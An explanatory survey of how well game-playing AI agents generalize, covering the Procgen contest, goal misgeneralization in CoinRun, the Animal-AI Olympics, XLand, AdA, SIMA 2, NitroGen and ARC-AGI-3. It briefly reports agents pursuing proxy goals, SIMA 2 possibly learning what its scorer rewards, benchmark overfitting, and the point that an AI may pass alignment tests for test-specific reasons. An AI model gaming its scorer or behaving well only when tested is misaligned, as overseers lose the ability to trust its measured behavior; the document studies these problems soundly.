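| Entry | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.61 (1st) | 0.77 (1st) |
| MSRL | 0.53 (2nd) | 0.67 (7th) |
| Joao Schapke | 0.44 (8th) | 0.73 (2nd) |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Microsoft Research's team, MSRL, used the same algorithm as the baseline but more than doubled the baseline's score by adding a penalty on large weights and tuning carefully. MSRL ranked much higher with 200 levels than with unlimited levels, while Schapke's program ranked much higher with unlimited levels, so fast learning and good generalization from few levels seem to be partly separate skills. The comparison is less exact because teams could submit a different program for each ranking.

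The code trained from scratch on each secret game, so the contest tested whether a training method was general rather than whether a single trained agent was. The final score averaged results over all 20 games, and developers had been able to practice on 16 of them, so a high rank mostly reflects performance on those public games.

### The moved coin

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, far more than earlier agents had needed to close the gap, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over pits and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

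Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. To tell the two apart formally, the researchers estimate how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, and how probable it would be if the agent were only reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules. They classify a failure as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the path is more probable under goal pursuit. In a small grid world, this method put the probability of goal-directed behavior at 99.99% for a player that headed for the goal's old position, and at about 7% for one that wandered off course. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

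To identify the goal that the CoinRun agent had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of a level permeable. The agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so it was not aiming for the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin did not measurably change them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates value had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

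The share of coins an agent collects can be a misleading measure here, because an agent can get the coin without aiming for it. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often a player would get the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the standard agent's greater skill at staying alive.

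Training on more levels of the same kind could not have exposed the problem, because "get the coin" and "run right until the level ends" earn the same reward on every ordinary CoinRun level. An agent following either rule would do equally well on any number of training levels and on unseen levels from the same generator, so its generalization gap would be zero. To find out which rule the agent has learned, researchers must test it on a level where the two rules lead to different places.

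When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin much more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. If running right picks up a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, an agent that always ran right would miss the coin in only about 0.9% of all training levels (2% × 45%). Even this small loss of reward was enough to change what agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that agents also learned to find coins anywhere when training coins could appear anywhere in the last 20% of a level.

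The amount of variation needed differs between environments, however. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. The agent learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer always led it to the cheese.

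Nothing in the training favored the coin over the end of the level, so it may seem unfair to call the agent's behavior a failure. A person would go for the coin, but only because people know from other games that coins are valuable. In another of the experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which is hard to call wrong. If the training levels leave the goal ambiguous, a perfect score on more levels like them can't show that the agent learned the intended goal. The same ambiguity affects alignment tests, where an AI system may behave well for reasons that apply only in the test.

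### From new levels to new games

Every agent that closed the gap did so on new levels from a generator it had trained on, which is local generalization on Chollet's scale. This refutes the idea that reinforcement learning can only memorize. But the CoinRun and Procgen experiments did not test an agent trained on one game on a different one, so they don't show whether it would have failed.

The results give some reason to doubt that training on a few dozen games would produce a general player. Agents needed thousands of levels to learn a single game properly, even though its levels all shared the same rules. Games differ far more than levels of one game do, so an agent with no prior knowledge might need a correspondingly large number of games. An agent that already knows something about games, as a person does, might need far fewer.

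Adding more games would also help only if they differed in relevant ways. If a thousand platform games all put the reward at the right-hand end, an agent could still succeed by moving right and ignoring the reward, as it could in 100,000 levels of CoinRun.

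## The Animal-AI Olympics: secret tests of named abilities

Comparative psychologists, who study how different species think, have dealt with ambiguities like the one in CoinRun for over a century. A rat that finds food in a maze may be remembering the route or following a scent, so experimenters remove the scent and check whether the rat still succeeds. The Animal-AI Olympics, a contest held in 2019, adapted such experiments for AI agents in a simulated 3D arena. The organizers grouped the tests by the ability each was meant to measure, such as understanding that a hidden object still exists.

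### What the entrants knew

Sixty teams spent four months training agents for the contest, according to *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020). The contest had 300 secret tasks, each in three slightly different versions, for a total of 900 tests. Developers had the arena and every kind of object that could appear in it, including walls, ramps, transparent tunnels, boxes to push, and zones that cost points or ended the attempt. They could build any practice arenas they liked. They knew that the agent had to collect food (green and yellow balls) before time ran out, and that the tests came from research on animals. When they submitted an agent to the private test server, they learned only how many tests it had passed.

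A small maze experiment illustrates why the organizers kept the tests secret. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, trained one agent on randomly varied two-by-two mazes and another among randomly placed walls that formed no maze. The maze-trained agent solved 99% of two-by-two mazes, and the other solved 64%. On circular mazes, new to both agents, the maze-trained agent solved 41% and the other 39%. Nearly all of the first agent's advantage was specific to the type of maze it had practiced.

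Each entry was a single agent that saw the arena through one camera and took every test without retraining, so the contest tested how general the agent itself was, not only the method used to build it.

### Testing for object permanence

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The contest had 90 tests of it. A later set of tests in the same arena added matching controls, which keep the layout of a test but remove the need for the ability. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used one that works like this:

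1. The agent starts at the top of a large ramp, overlooking 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
2. Food falls into one of the holes and disappears from view.
3. The agent has to go to the right hole and drop into it.
4. In the control version, the holes are shallow, so the food stays visible.

An agent that fails both versions may just be bad at steering. One that passes the control but fails the hidden version can evidently see and steer, and has probably lost track of the food. To confirm that the test works this way, the researchers wrote a rule-based agent with no memory, which approaches any food it sees, avoids danger and goes around walls. It passed 58% of the controls but 4% of the hidden tests. Children aged four to seven passed 71% of the controls and 69% of the hidden tests.

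The researchers also trained ten agents by reinforcement learning. The agent that did best on the controls used Dreamer-v3, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. It passed 70% of the controls and 6% of the hidden tests. It had practiced on all the controls and none of the hidden tests, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but two other Dreamer-v3 agents that had practiced on a sample of the hidden tests did no better on those tests.

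Passing the hidden version doesn't prove object permanence either, because an agent could pass by always going where it last saw food. The researchers therefore added a second test, based on an experiment with chicks. Food starts rolling from the middle of the arena, and in some versions the lights go out while it is still equally far from both sides. When they come back on, the food is behind a wall, so an agent that goes where it last saw the food won't find it. Looking behind the biggest wall would often work here, but not in the test with holes, which has no walls.

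Even so, the agent with no memory passed 49% of the chick tests, presumably because it sometimes came across the food while going around walls. A score of about half on these tests is therefore no evidence of object permanence.

### Which abilities the agents showed

Denys Makoviichuk's agent, Trrrrr, won the competition. It used PPO, the algorithm from the Sonic and Procgen experiments, with a form of memory added. Makoviichuk designed practice arenas by hand, watched how the agent behaved on a private set of tests, and adjusted the training to correct its mistakes. For example, the agent earned a small reward for moving upward, which taught it to seek out ramps.

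The contest used ten categories of 90 tests each. For their analysis, Crosby and colleagues sorted the same tests into 12 types. They compared the entries with a simple hand-written program that steers toward food-colored pixels and away from danger-colored ones. The averages below cover only the entries that beat this program overall, and the best results come from more than one entry:

| Type of task | Tests | Color-following program | Average entry | Best entry |
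|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Y-shaped mazes with two visible options | 69 | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Lights going off | 90 | 28.9% | 40.5% | 57.8% |
| Changed colors and surprising layouts | 90 | 26.7% | 35.0% | 54.4% |
| Mazes with several arms | 54 | 7.4% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
| Choosing the larger number | 90 | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Waiting for a better reward | 30 | 32.1% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
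| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Detours | 45 | 0.0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Working out where food must be | 27 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

The winner passed fewer than half of the 900 tests, since even an imaginary agent with the best result in every row would have passed about 49%. The color-following program passed about 28%. The organizers' Animal-AI Olympics results page lists a team called cso, not the winner, with the top score in the Y-shaped mazes, 61 out of 69.

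The leading agents could find their way to food and choose between rewards they could see. The best could often keep going when the lights went off. They were poor at detours, where the agent must first move away from visible food, and at finding food that had gone out of sight. Almost none could use one object to get another. The best agents reliably solved every version of a task only in the introductory tasks and the mazes.

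Crosby and colleagues also checked how evenly each entry's successes were spread across categories. They counted an agent that scored about 40% in every category as more general than one that averaged 40% by doing very well in a few categories and failing the rest. Only Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, met their threshold for generality. The top agents therefore hadn't won by specializing in a few kinds of test, although they were far from competent across the whole range.

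### Children and language models

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the contest's tasks, four from each category, into an online game. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 entries that had managed the simplest tasks. The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the entries 34%. Scores did not differ significantly in the two easiest categories, finding food and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did significantly better in the other eight. Trrrrr and ironbar each earned 49%, ahead of roughly a fifth of the children.

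The children had the advantages of twice as much time for each task and the chance to learn from one task to the next. But they played at home without supervision, and their experience with video games seemed to explain their results better than their age did. Beyret and colleagues had put human performance on the tests at close to 100%, which was clearly too high for children of this age.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks. These language models, which had no special training for the arena, did worse than the contest's leading entries. They received an image, wrote a short script of moves and turns, and got another image after it ran. They solved some tasks in the two easiest categories and only a few in the others. None of them did better in any category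 than the contest's top ten entries had done overall. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no notable difference.

These results reflect the test conditions more than the models' understanding of physical objects. A model that turned halfway around in one move could miss food beside it, because it saw nothing until the turn was complete. Models often narrowly missed the food and had to turn back, and each attempt allowed at most 30 scripts. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been the main difficulty in some tasks. All three models are also more than two years old, and far more capable ones have replaced them.

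### What the labels add, and when they mislead

A profile of scores by category is more useful than an average for deciding where to use an agent. Trrrrr and ironbar had almost identical averages on the 40 tasks (0.488 and 0.490), but in the simplest category ironbar did better than 97% of the children and Trrrrr better than only 46%. When the tasks had unfamiliar colors and shapes, ironbar was near the bottom of the children's range and Trrrrr was somewhat higher. Each category had only four tasks, so one or two tasks could easily account for these differences, but the same pattern appears in larger tests. *AgentVQA* (2026) compared 22 models that interpret images on questions about robotics, web browsing and games, and found that the strongest model varied by field.

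A task may not measure the ability its category is named for. In the contest's number tests, the average entry passed 40.7% and the color-following program passed 41.1%. That program can't count, and it probably did well because a larger pile of food shows more color. The average entry's score is therefore no evidence of counting. Failures can also mislead. Many agents failed the gravity tests because they had trained mostly with food on the ground and didn't recognize it in the upper half of their view, so their results don't show whether they understood falling objects.

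The children's results suggest a similar problem with tool use. Most of the children failed two tasks that required them to drag food out of a danger zone with a hook-like block. Voudouris and colleagues point out that infants can solve a physical version by about 42 weeks, by pulling a string. The arena has no "pull" action, so players had to push the block or back into it, often while facing away from the food. A six-year-old who fails at this still understands cause and effect at least as well as an infant does.

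Later tests have had the same weakness. *CheeseBench* (2026) gave language models text versions of rodent experiments, including one where a rat swims in a pool to find a hidden platform. The text map showed the platform as a visible symbol. A route-finding program scored 100%, which the paper attributes to reading the symbol rather than searching. According to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), poorly designed animal experiments also obscured object permanence in dogs at first, but researchers now credit dogs with it because several independent measures agree.

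Defenders of ability testing can reply that controls and varied tasks expose these errors. The comparison with the color-following program revealed the problem with the number tests, and varied tasks showed that Trrrrr had no general skill at detours. It got around one Y-shaped fence but failed when the agent and the food were placed differently around the same kind of fence.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, took this reply further. They object that category averages depend heavily on who sorts the tasks, and that they predict new tasks poorly. Their alternative describes each task by what it demands, such as how far away and how small the food is, and estimates the abilities that would best explain an agent's successes and failures. In simplified form:

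chance of success = chance of seeing the food × chance of reaching it

Each chance rises the more the agent's ability exceeds the demand. If an agent has a 90% chance of seeing a distant ball and a 50% chance of reaching it, it should succeed 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. The two chances multiply because good steering doesn't help an agent that can't see the ball.

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 agents from the contest on 69 simple tasks. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the method predicted results on held-out tasks better than the agent's average did. They then tested the method on agents whose abilities were known. One team simulated 30 agents with chosen strengths and weaknesses in object permanence and related skills, and another team tried to work out those profiles from the results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly,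 and was especially good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent.

However, it couldn't identify the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with habits such as going to where the food was last visible. It also misjudged an agent whose object permanence was limited to tasks with cups, because the statistical model didn't include the type of task. Varied tests can therefore correct a misleading label only for shortcuts that researchers have thought of, and only if the analysis tracks which tasks each shortcut would fail on.

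## Agents trained across many games: when breadth carries over

An agent may need to practice more games than people could design by hand before it can play unfamiliar ones. In 2021 DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates both the games and the levels. DeepMind (2021) presented it as a way to overcome the limits of systems like AlphaZero, which had to train separately on each game. XLand and the systems that followed it provide the best evidence that training on many tasks can produce an agent that handles new ones.

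### How XLand generates a game

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), each XLand task combines a world, a game and up to two other players. The world is a walled landscape of floors and ramps, scattered with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colors. Each player can carry objects and has a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or briefly removes an object or player from the world.

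The game gives every player a goal. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding, seeing or being near something, using "and", "or" and "not". Hide and seek takes two lines:

```
seeker: see(me, opponent)
hider:  not(see(opponent, me))
```

A player earns one point for every time step in which its goal is true. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the maximum score is 900. The agent receives its own goal and a view of the world from its player's position, but not the other players' goals or its own score, so it has to work out from the view whether it has succeeded.

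Goals made of three alternatives with three conditions each allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. The games are less varied than that number suggests, because many differ only in details such as the color of a sphere, and all share the same controls and physics. Still, they differ in what the player has to achieve, whereas all CoinRun levels have the same goal.

### Choosing what to practice

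Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn much from. The researchers therefore had the agent and a player that acts at random try each proposed task ten times, and used the task for training only if it passed three tests. With the thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, the tests would be:

1. The agent hasn't mastered the task: none of its ten attempts scores above 450.
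2. The agent can make some progress: every attempt beats the random player by at least 2 points.
3. The task isn't trivial: the random player averages less than 5 points.

The right thresholds change as an agent improves. The researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and periodically replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. They repeated this process for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

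Removing the game-selection filter from one stage of training cut performance by about 65%, so a vast supply of games was not enough on its own.

### Results on games kept out of training

The final agent scored at least one point out of 900 on every held-out task that a person could have solved, which is a low bar. On the median game it scored 112% of the reference score, but the reference was the best combination of earlier DeepMind agents, not a human player. The same kind of program generated both the training games and the test games, so the test games were new more in their details than in kind.

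The 42 hand-designed tasks are a harder test. They include versions of capture the flag, hide and seek and king of the hill, and some contain situations that the generator could not produce. The agent averaged 585 points across all 42, or 65% of the maximum.

In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, although every floor had been accessible in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been a general habit of moving objects around when the agent didn't know what to do. Even so, the agent recognized that it could use the slab as a ramp.

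Its failures often involved something that had always been true in training. No training world had a chasm that players couldn't climb out of, and the agent walked into one and got stuck. It also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was following it. The winners of the video game competition had similarly relied on their commands always working in much the same way.

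On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the researchers compared the agent with a new one trained from scratch on each task:

| Agent | Average share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| New agent, 30 minutes of training on the task | 9% |
| XLand agent, no training on the task | 39% |
| XLand agent, 30 minutes of training on the task | 77% |

The new agent scored nothing on most of these tasks, while the XLand agent learned to lead its follower within the 30 minutes. The XLand agent's earlier training had clearly given it something reusable. The comparison favors the XLand agent in one respect, since it had already practiced for billions of steps and the new agent got only 100 million. It shows how much time broad training saves on a new task without showing how well a specialist could eventually do.

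This was mostly what Chollet calls system-centric generalization, because the tasks were new to the agent but the same team designed the world, the training and the tests.

### AdA: finding out the rules by trial and error

The XLand agent was given its goal and had only one attempt at each task. DeepMind's next system, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), gets several attempts. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) adds rules to XLand that make objects react with one another. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and be replaced by a purple cube. The researchers can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment.

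A test works like this:

1. The agent tries an unfamiliar task for 10 to 40 seconds.
2. The world returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory of what happened.
3. The agent tries again, up to 13 times in the main tests.
4. The researchers record its score on the last attempt.

The agent's network doesn't change during the test, so any improvement must come from what it remembers. It learned to use its memory this way in training, where it got one to six attempts at each task and received more reward if it made good use of the early ones.

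AdA's score improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. In a task where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, it tried combinations until it found the right one, then repeated the solution more efficiently. On 30 hand-made tasks, its median score rose at least as steeply as human players' over the first few attempts. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast each learned than of who played better. People could also solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object to move another, which hardly ever happens in XLand.

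Bauer and colleagues also tested directly whether more training tasks help. They trained agents of the same size on tasks from two pools:

- Smaller pool: 4,000 worlds × 50,000 games = 200 million tasks
- Larger pool: 50,000 worlds × 500,000 games = 25 billion tasks

Agents trained on the larger pool did better on held-out tasks, especially the ones they found hardest. The larger of two networks gained more from the extra tasks. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a smaller pool, although even the smaller pool contained 200 million tasks. Alternatively, a small network may be unable to use so much variety.

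This is the most direct evidence here that breadth itself improves transfer, because the comparison varied the number of tasks and not just the amount of practice. However, the researchers ran each version only once, having seen little variation between repeated runs. Both task pools also came from the same generator, so the result provides little evidence about whether training in XLand would help with a game like Minecraft.

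### From generated games to commercial ones

Researchers were also training single networks to play many existing games. Two well-known attempts from 2022 were Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which learned from recorded play. Bauer and colleagues contrast AdA with both models, which relied on extra help with new tasks. Gato used prompts, and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer needed fine-tuning, meaning further training on the new game. A network that plays many games hasn't necessarily learned anything that works in the next one. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise treat strong play within one game and transfer to another as separate achievements.

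More recent systems play commercial games from the screen image, using the same controls as a person. One is Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), which follows instructions such as "gather wood". The team started with a version of Gemini, Google's language model, and trained it on recordings of human play and then by reinforcement learning. It trained in three research simulators and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim.

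The team measured SIMA 2's success rate in two games kept out of its training, ASKA, a Viking survival game released in an early version in 2024, and Minecraft, where they used 50 kinds of task from an existing benchmark. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by over 10% in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 kinds, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

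These games were also difficult for people. Players who had never tried them completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team consider SIMA 2's first attempts to be approaching this level. But they counted only each person's first attempts, because people understood a game's basic mechanics after two or three tasks and may well do better on later ones.

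ASKA also resembles games that SIMA 2 trained on. One of them, Valheim, is another Viking survival game, and the team note that ASKA calls for many skills that the training games share, such as gathering resources, crafting and using menus. The team also kept The Gunk, a less familiar game, out of training. SIMA 2 got through its first 15 to 20 minutes, but with a person giving it instructions along the way.

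SIMA 2 could also improve at ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, another Gemini model scored the attempts, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks, it initially reached the passing score on fewer than a quarter, and eventually on all of them. Its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. Because the same Gemini-based scoring was both the training signal and the measure of success, SIMA 2 may partly have learned what the scorer rewards. A separate check gave stronger evidence. After practicing tasks that Gemini had chosen, SIMA 2 got much further through the game's sequence of inventions than before and built a shelter within an hour, although ASKA was no longer a held-out game by then.

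### NitroGen and the value of a head start

The SIMA Team mainly compared its agent with SIMA 1, which doesn't show how an agent trained from scratch on ASKA would have done. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) did compare their agent with one trained from scratch. Their agent learned by imitating players in 40,000 hours of online videos from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that show the player's gamepad in a corner of the screen with the pressed buttons lit up, and trained a program to detect which buttons were pressed. They then covered the gamepad in the training images, since NitroGen could otherwise have learned to read the button presses from it.

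NitroGen completed a reasonable share of tasks in ten games without further training, but those games were not held out. To test transfer, the researchers trained it again without one game, then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of play from that game. A new network with the same design got the same fine-tuning data and computation. They did this for two games:

| Held-out game and type of task | Relative gain over training from scratch |
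|---|---|
| Top-down dungeon game, average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game, average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Same role-playing game, 30 hours of data: combat | 52% |
| Same role-playing game, 30 hours of data: navigation | 25% |
| Same role-playing game, 30 hours of data: tasks particular to the game | 5% |

These are relative gains. If the new network completed 40% of the combat tasks, a 52% gain would make that 40% × 1.52 = 60.8%, or about 21 percentage points more.

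Training on many games helped where the new game resembled them. Action role-playing games make up about 35% of the training hours, and combat and navigation work similarly in many of them. Earlier training barely helped with tasks specific to the held-out game. According to the paper's abstract, NitroGen "transfers effectively to unseen games". The 52% cited there is the best of these results and came after training on 30 hours of examples from the new game. The study didn't vary the number of games, so it doesn't show that training on 1,000 games works better than training on 50 for the same number of hours.

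*Game-TARS* (2025) reports that its model, which also trained on many games, needed no such fine-tuning to outperform first-time human players in two unfamiliar browser games, one about jumping and one about flying an airplane. Like the NitroGen team, the researchers paused the games while the model chose its actions, which removed the time pressure that makes such games hard for people.

### Why an agent succeeds in a new game

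An agent can do well in a held-out game for at least three reasons. Games share conventions, such as a stick that moves the character or a red bar that shows its health. If the agent is built on a language model, the model's training text may have described the game, or included facts that apply to it, such as that axes cut down trees. The agent may also learn the game while playing it. Each of these helps in different games. Familiar conventions won't help with an unusual interface, and knowledge from text won't help if a game's rules contradict it.

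The systems differ in which explanations are available:

| System | Shared conventions | Language pretraining | Learning during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agent | Yes | No | Limited to a single attempt |
| AdA | Yes | No | Yes, across attempts |
| NitroGen | Yes | No language input | No |
| SIMA 2 | Yes | Yes | Limited by a short memory |

NitroGen chooses its actions from a single image, so it has no memory of what it just tried, and it can't read instructions. Its gains are therefore good evidence that shared conventions carry over between games. Some of the gains could have another source, though, because its image encoder is of a type that learns from pictures paired with text.

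AdA's first attempt shows what it can do with existing skills, and its improvement over later attempts shows what it has learned during play. An even stricter test would add a control group whose memory is erased between attempts. If the control group's scores rose just as much, something other than learning during play would be causing the improvement.

The effect of language pretraining is the hardest to separate out, and it matters most for SIMA 2. The SIMA Team ran two Gemini models on the ten training environments without any training on games, and the models succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks, so knowledge from text was not enough to control a character. But SIMA 2 may still have needed that knowledge to succeed in Minecraft, which people have written about extensively. ASKA is a better test because it is newer, though much of what a player needs to know there, such as what a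 campfire looks like, is also common knowledge.

A cleaner experiment would compare four agents on the same held-out game: one with language pretraining, one with game training, one with both and one with neither. If only the agent with both did well, neither kind of training alone would explain its success. Researchers could also swap the buttons, change the graphics or replace the names of objects, and see which change lowers scores most. Botos and colleagues replaced the names by describing objects to language models only by color. People should play the altered games too, since some changes, such as removing readable menus, make a game harder for everyone.

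Training on games can also weaken an agent's other abilities. After learning to play games, SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower in relative terms than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on a test of graduate-level science. The SIMA Team call these losses modest, and they are small compared with the improvement in play. SIMA 2 also still needs someone to tell it what to do, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 a system has to discover both the goal and the rules.

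## ARC-AGI-3: language models in games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games without instructions. A player sees a grid of colored cells, tries an action, and has to work out from the result how the game works and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark in March 2026. By then the foundation had concluded that AI developers could prepare for Chollet's earlier ARC puzzles without seeing the hidden ones.

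### How hidden puzzles became predictable

In the original puzzles from 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" colored grids, infers the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. Some puzzles were public, but contest organizers scored entries on others they kept secret. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, networks that kept training during the test raised the top score to 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used harder puzzles, which take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30.

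Keeping test puzzles hidden stops developers from memorizing the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* points out that if the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, developers can produce practice material that covers both. They have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style. They then check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this could yield millions of puzzles. The model would then have practiced on puzzles similar to most of the hidden ones, and would need little of the on-the-spot adaptation that Chollet wanted to measure.

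Contestants openly generated puzzles for practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that the team NVARC, which won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 24.03%, relied heavily on such puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score a year later was 91.25%. Either better reasoning or practice on a denser sample of possible puzzles could explain the rise.

The Foundation believes that leading commercial models had also been trained on ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC files use those numbers for those colors, but the Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its color codes.

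The slip is good evidence that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It doesn't show that any hidden puzzle leaked, because the public puzzles use the same color codes. It also doesn't show how much the familiarity raised Gemini's score, since a model that knows 3 means green still has to solve the puzzle. The case for overfitting therefore depends mostly on how easily a developer could generate similar puzzles. The Foundation responded by making the next benchmark's hidden tasks unlike its public ones.

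### Games with no stated goal

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In the public game cd82, one key rotates a container and another applies paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to recreate a pattern shown in the top-left corner.

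The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as pictures of keys or green for "go". The games therefore lack many of the conventions that could have helped SIMA 2 and NitroGen in unfamiliar commercial games.

The Foundation divided the games into three sets:

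| Set | Games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstrations that anyone can play and study |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official tests of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The prize contest |

The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers. Contest entries run without internet access. The games in both hidden sets are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. The organizers of the 2014 video game competition instead arranged their games so that developers would already have seen every feature of the secret ones.

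The Foundation also tested whether its games differed enough from one another. For any two games, it asked whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, two games with separate 200-line solutions are probably too similar if one program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both. This test is a practical version of Chollet's suggestion that two games are the same task if the simplest program for one also plays the other.

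The test should keep the effective number of games from falling far below the nominal number, which happened with learning methods on Atari. But it can't compare the hidden games with practice games that an AI company has generated privately.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Humans can solve 100% of the games by this standard, as the Foundation states, but a typical person would not finish every one. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

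### Scoring by the number of actions

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so the benchmark counts the actions a player needs on first meeting a game. The baseline for each level comes from ranking the people who finished it by their number of actions and taking the upper median. If five people finished, that is the third best. An AI system that finishes the level gets:

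level score = (baseline actions / AI's actions)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because luck is more likely to help on the easy early levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose that a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. An agent finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck:

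| Level | Actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (10/10)² = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | (10/20)² = 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | (10/40)² = 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | Unfinished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The game score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1875) / 15 = 11.25%, although the agent finished three of the five levels. If it had matched the baseline on all three, it would have scored 6/15 = 40%.

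Squaring the ratio penalizes blind trial and error, but it also makes scores climb abruptly as agents improve. An agent that finishes every level with four times the baseline number of actions scores 6.25%. Halving its actions raises its score to 25%, and halving them again raises it to 100%.

The baseline is also stricter than ordinary human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. However, the score does not count how much computation an AI system uses, so a model can reason at length before each move without losing points.

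### Overfitting to games and overfitting to a genre

A language model can't play these games without a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A harness can also contain a good deal of its designer's insight into the games. The Foundation therefore watches for overfitting in the harness as well as in the model, and distinguishes two kinds.

Task-specific overfitting happens when developers use their knowledge of particular public games to train or configure a system, then test it on those same games. The Foundation showed how little such a result can mean when it released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human moves.

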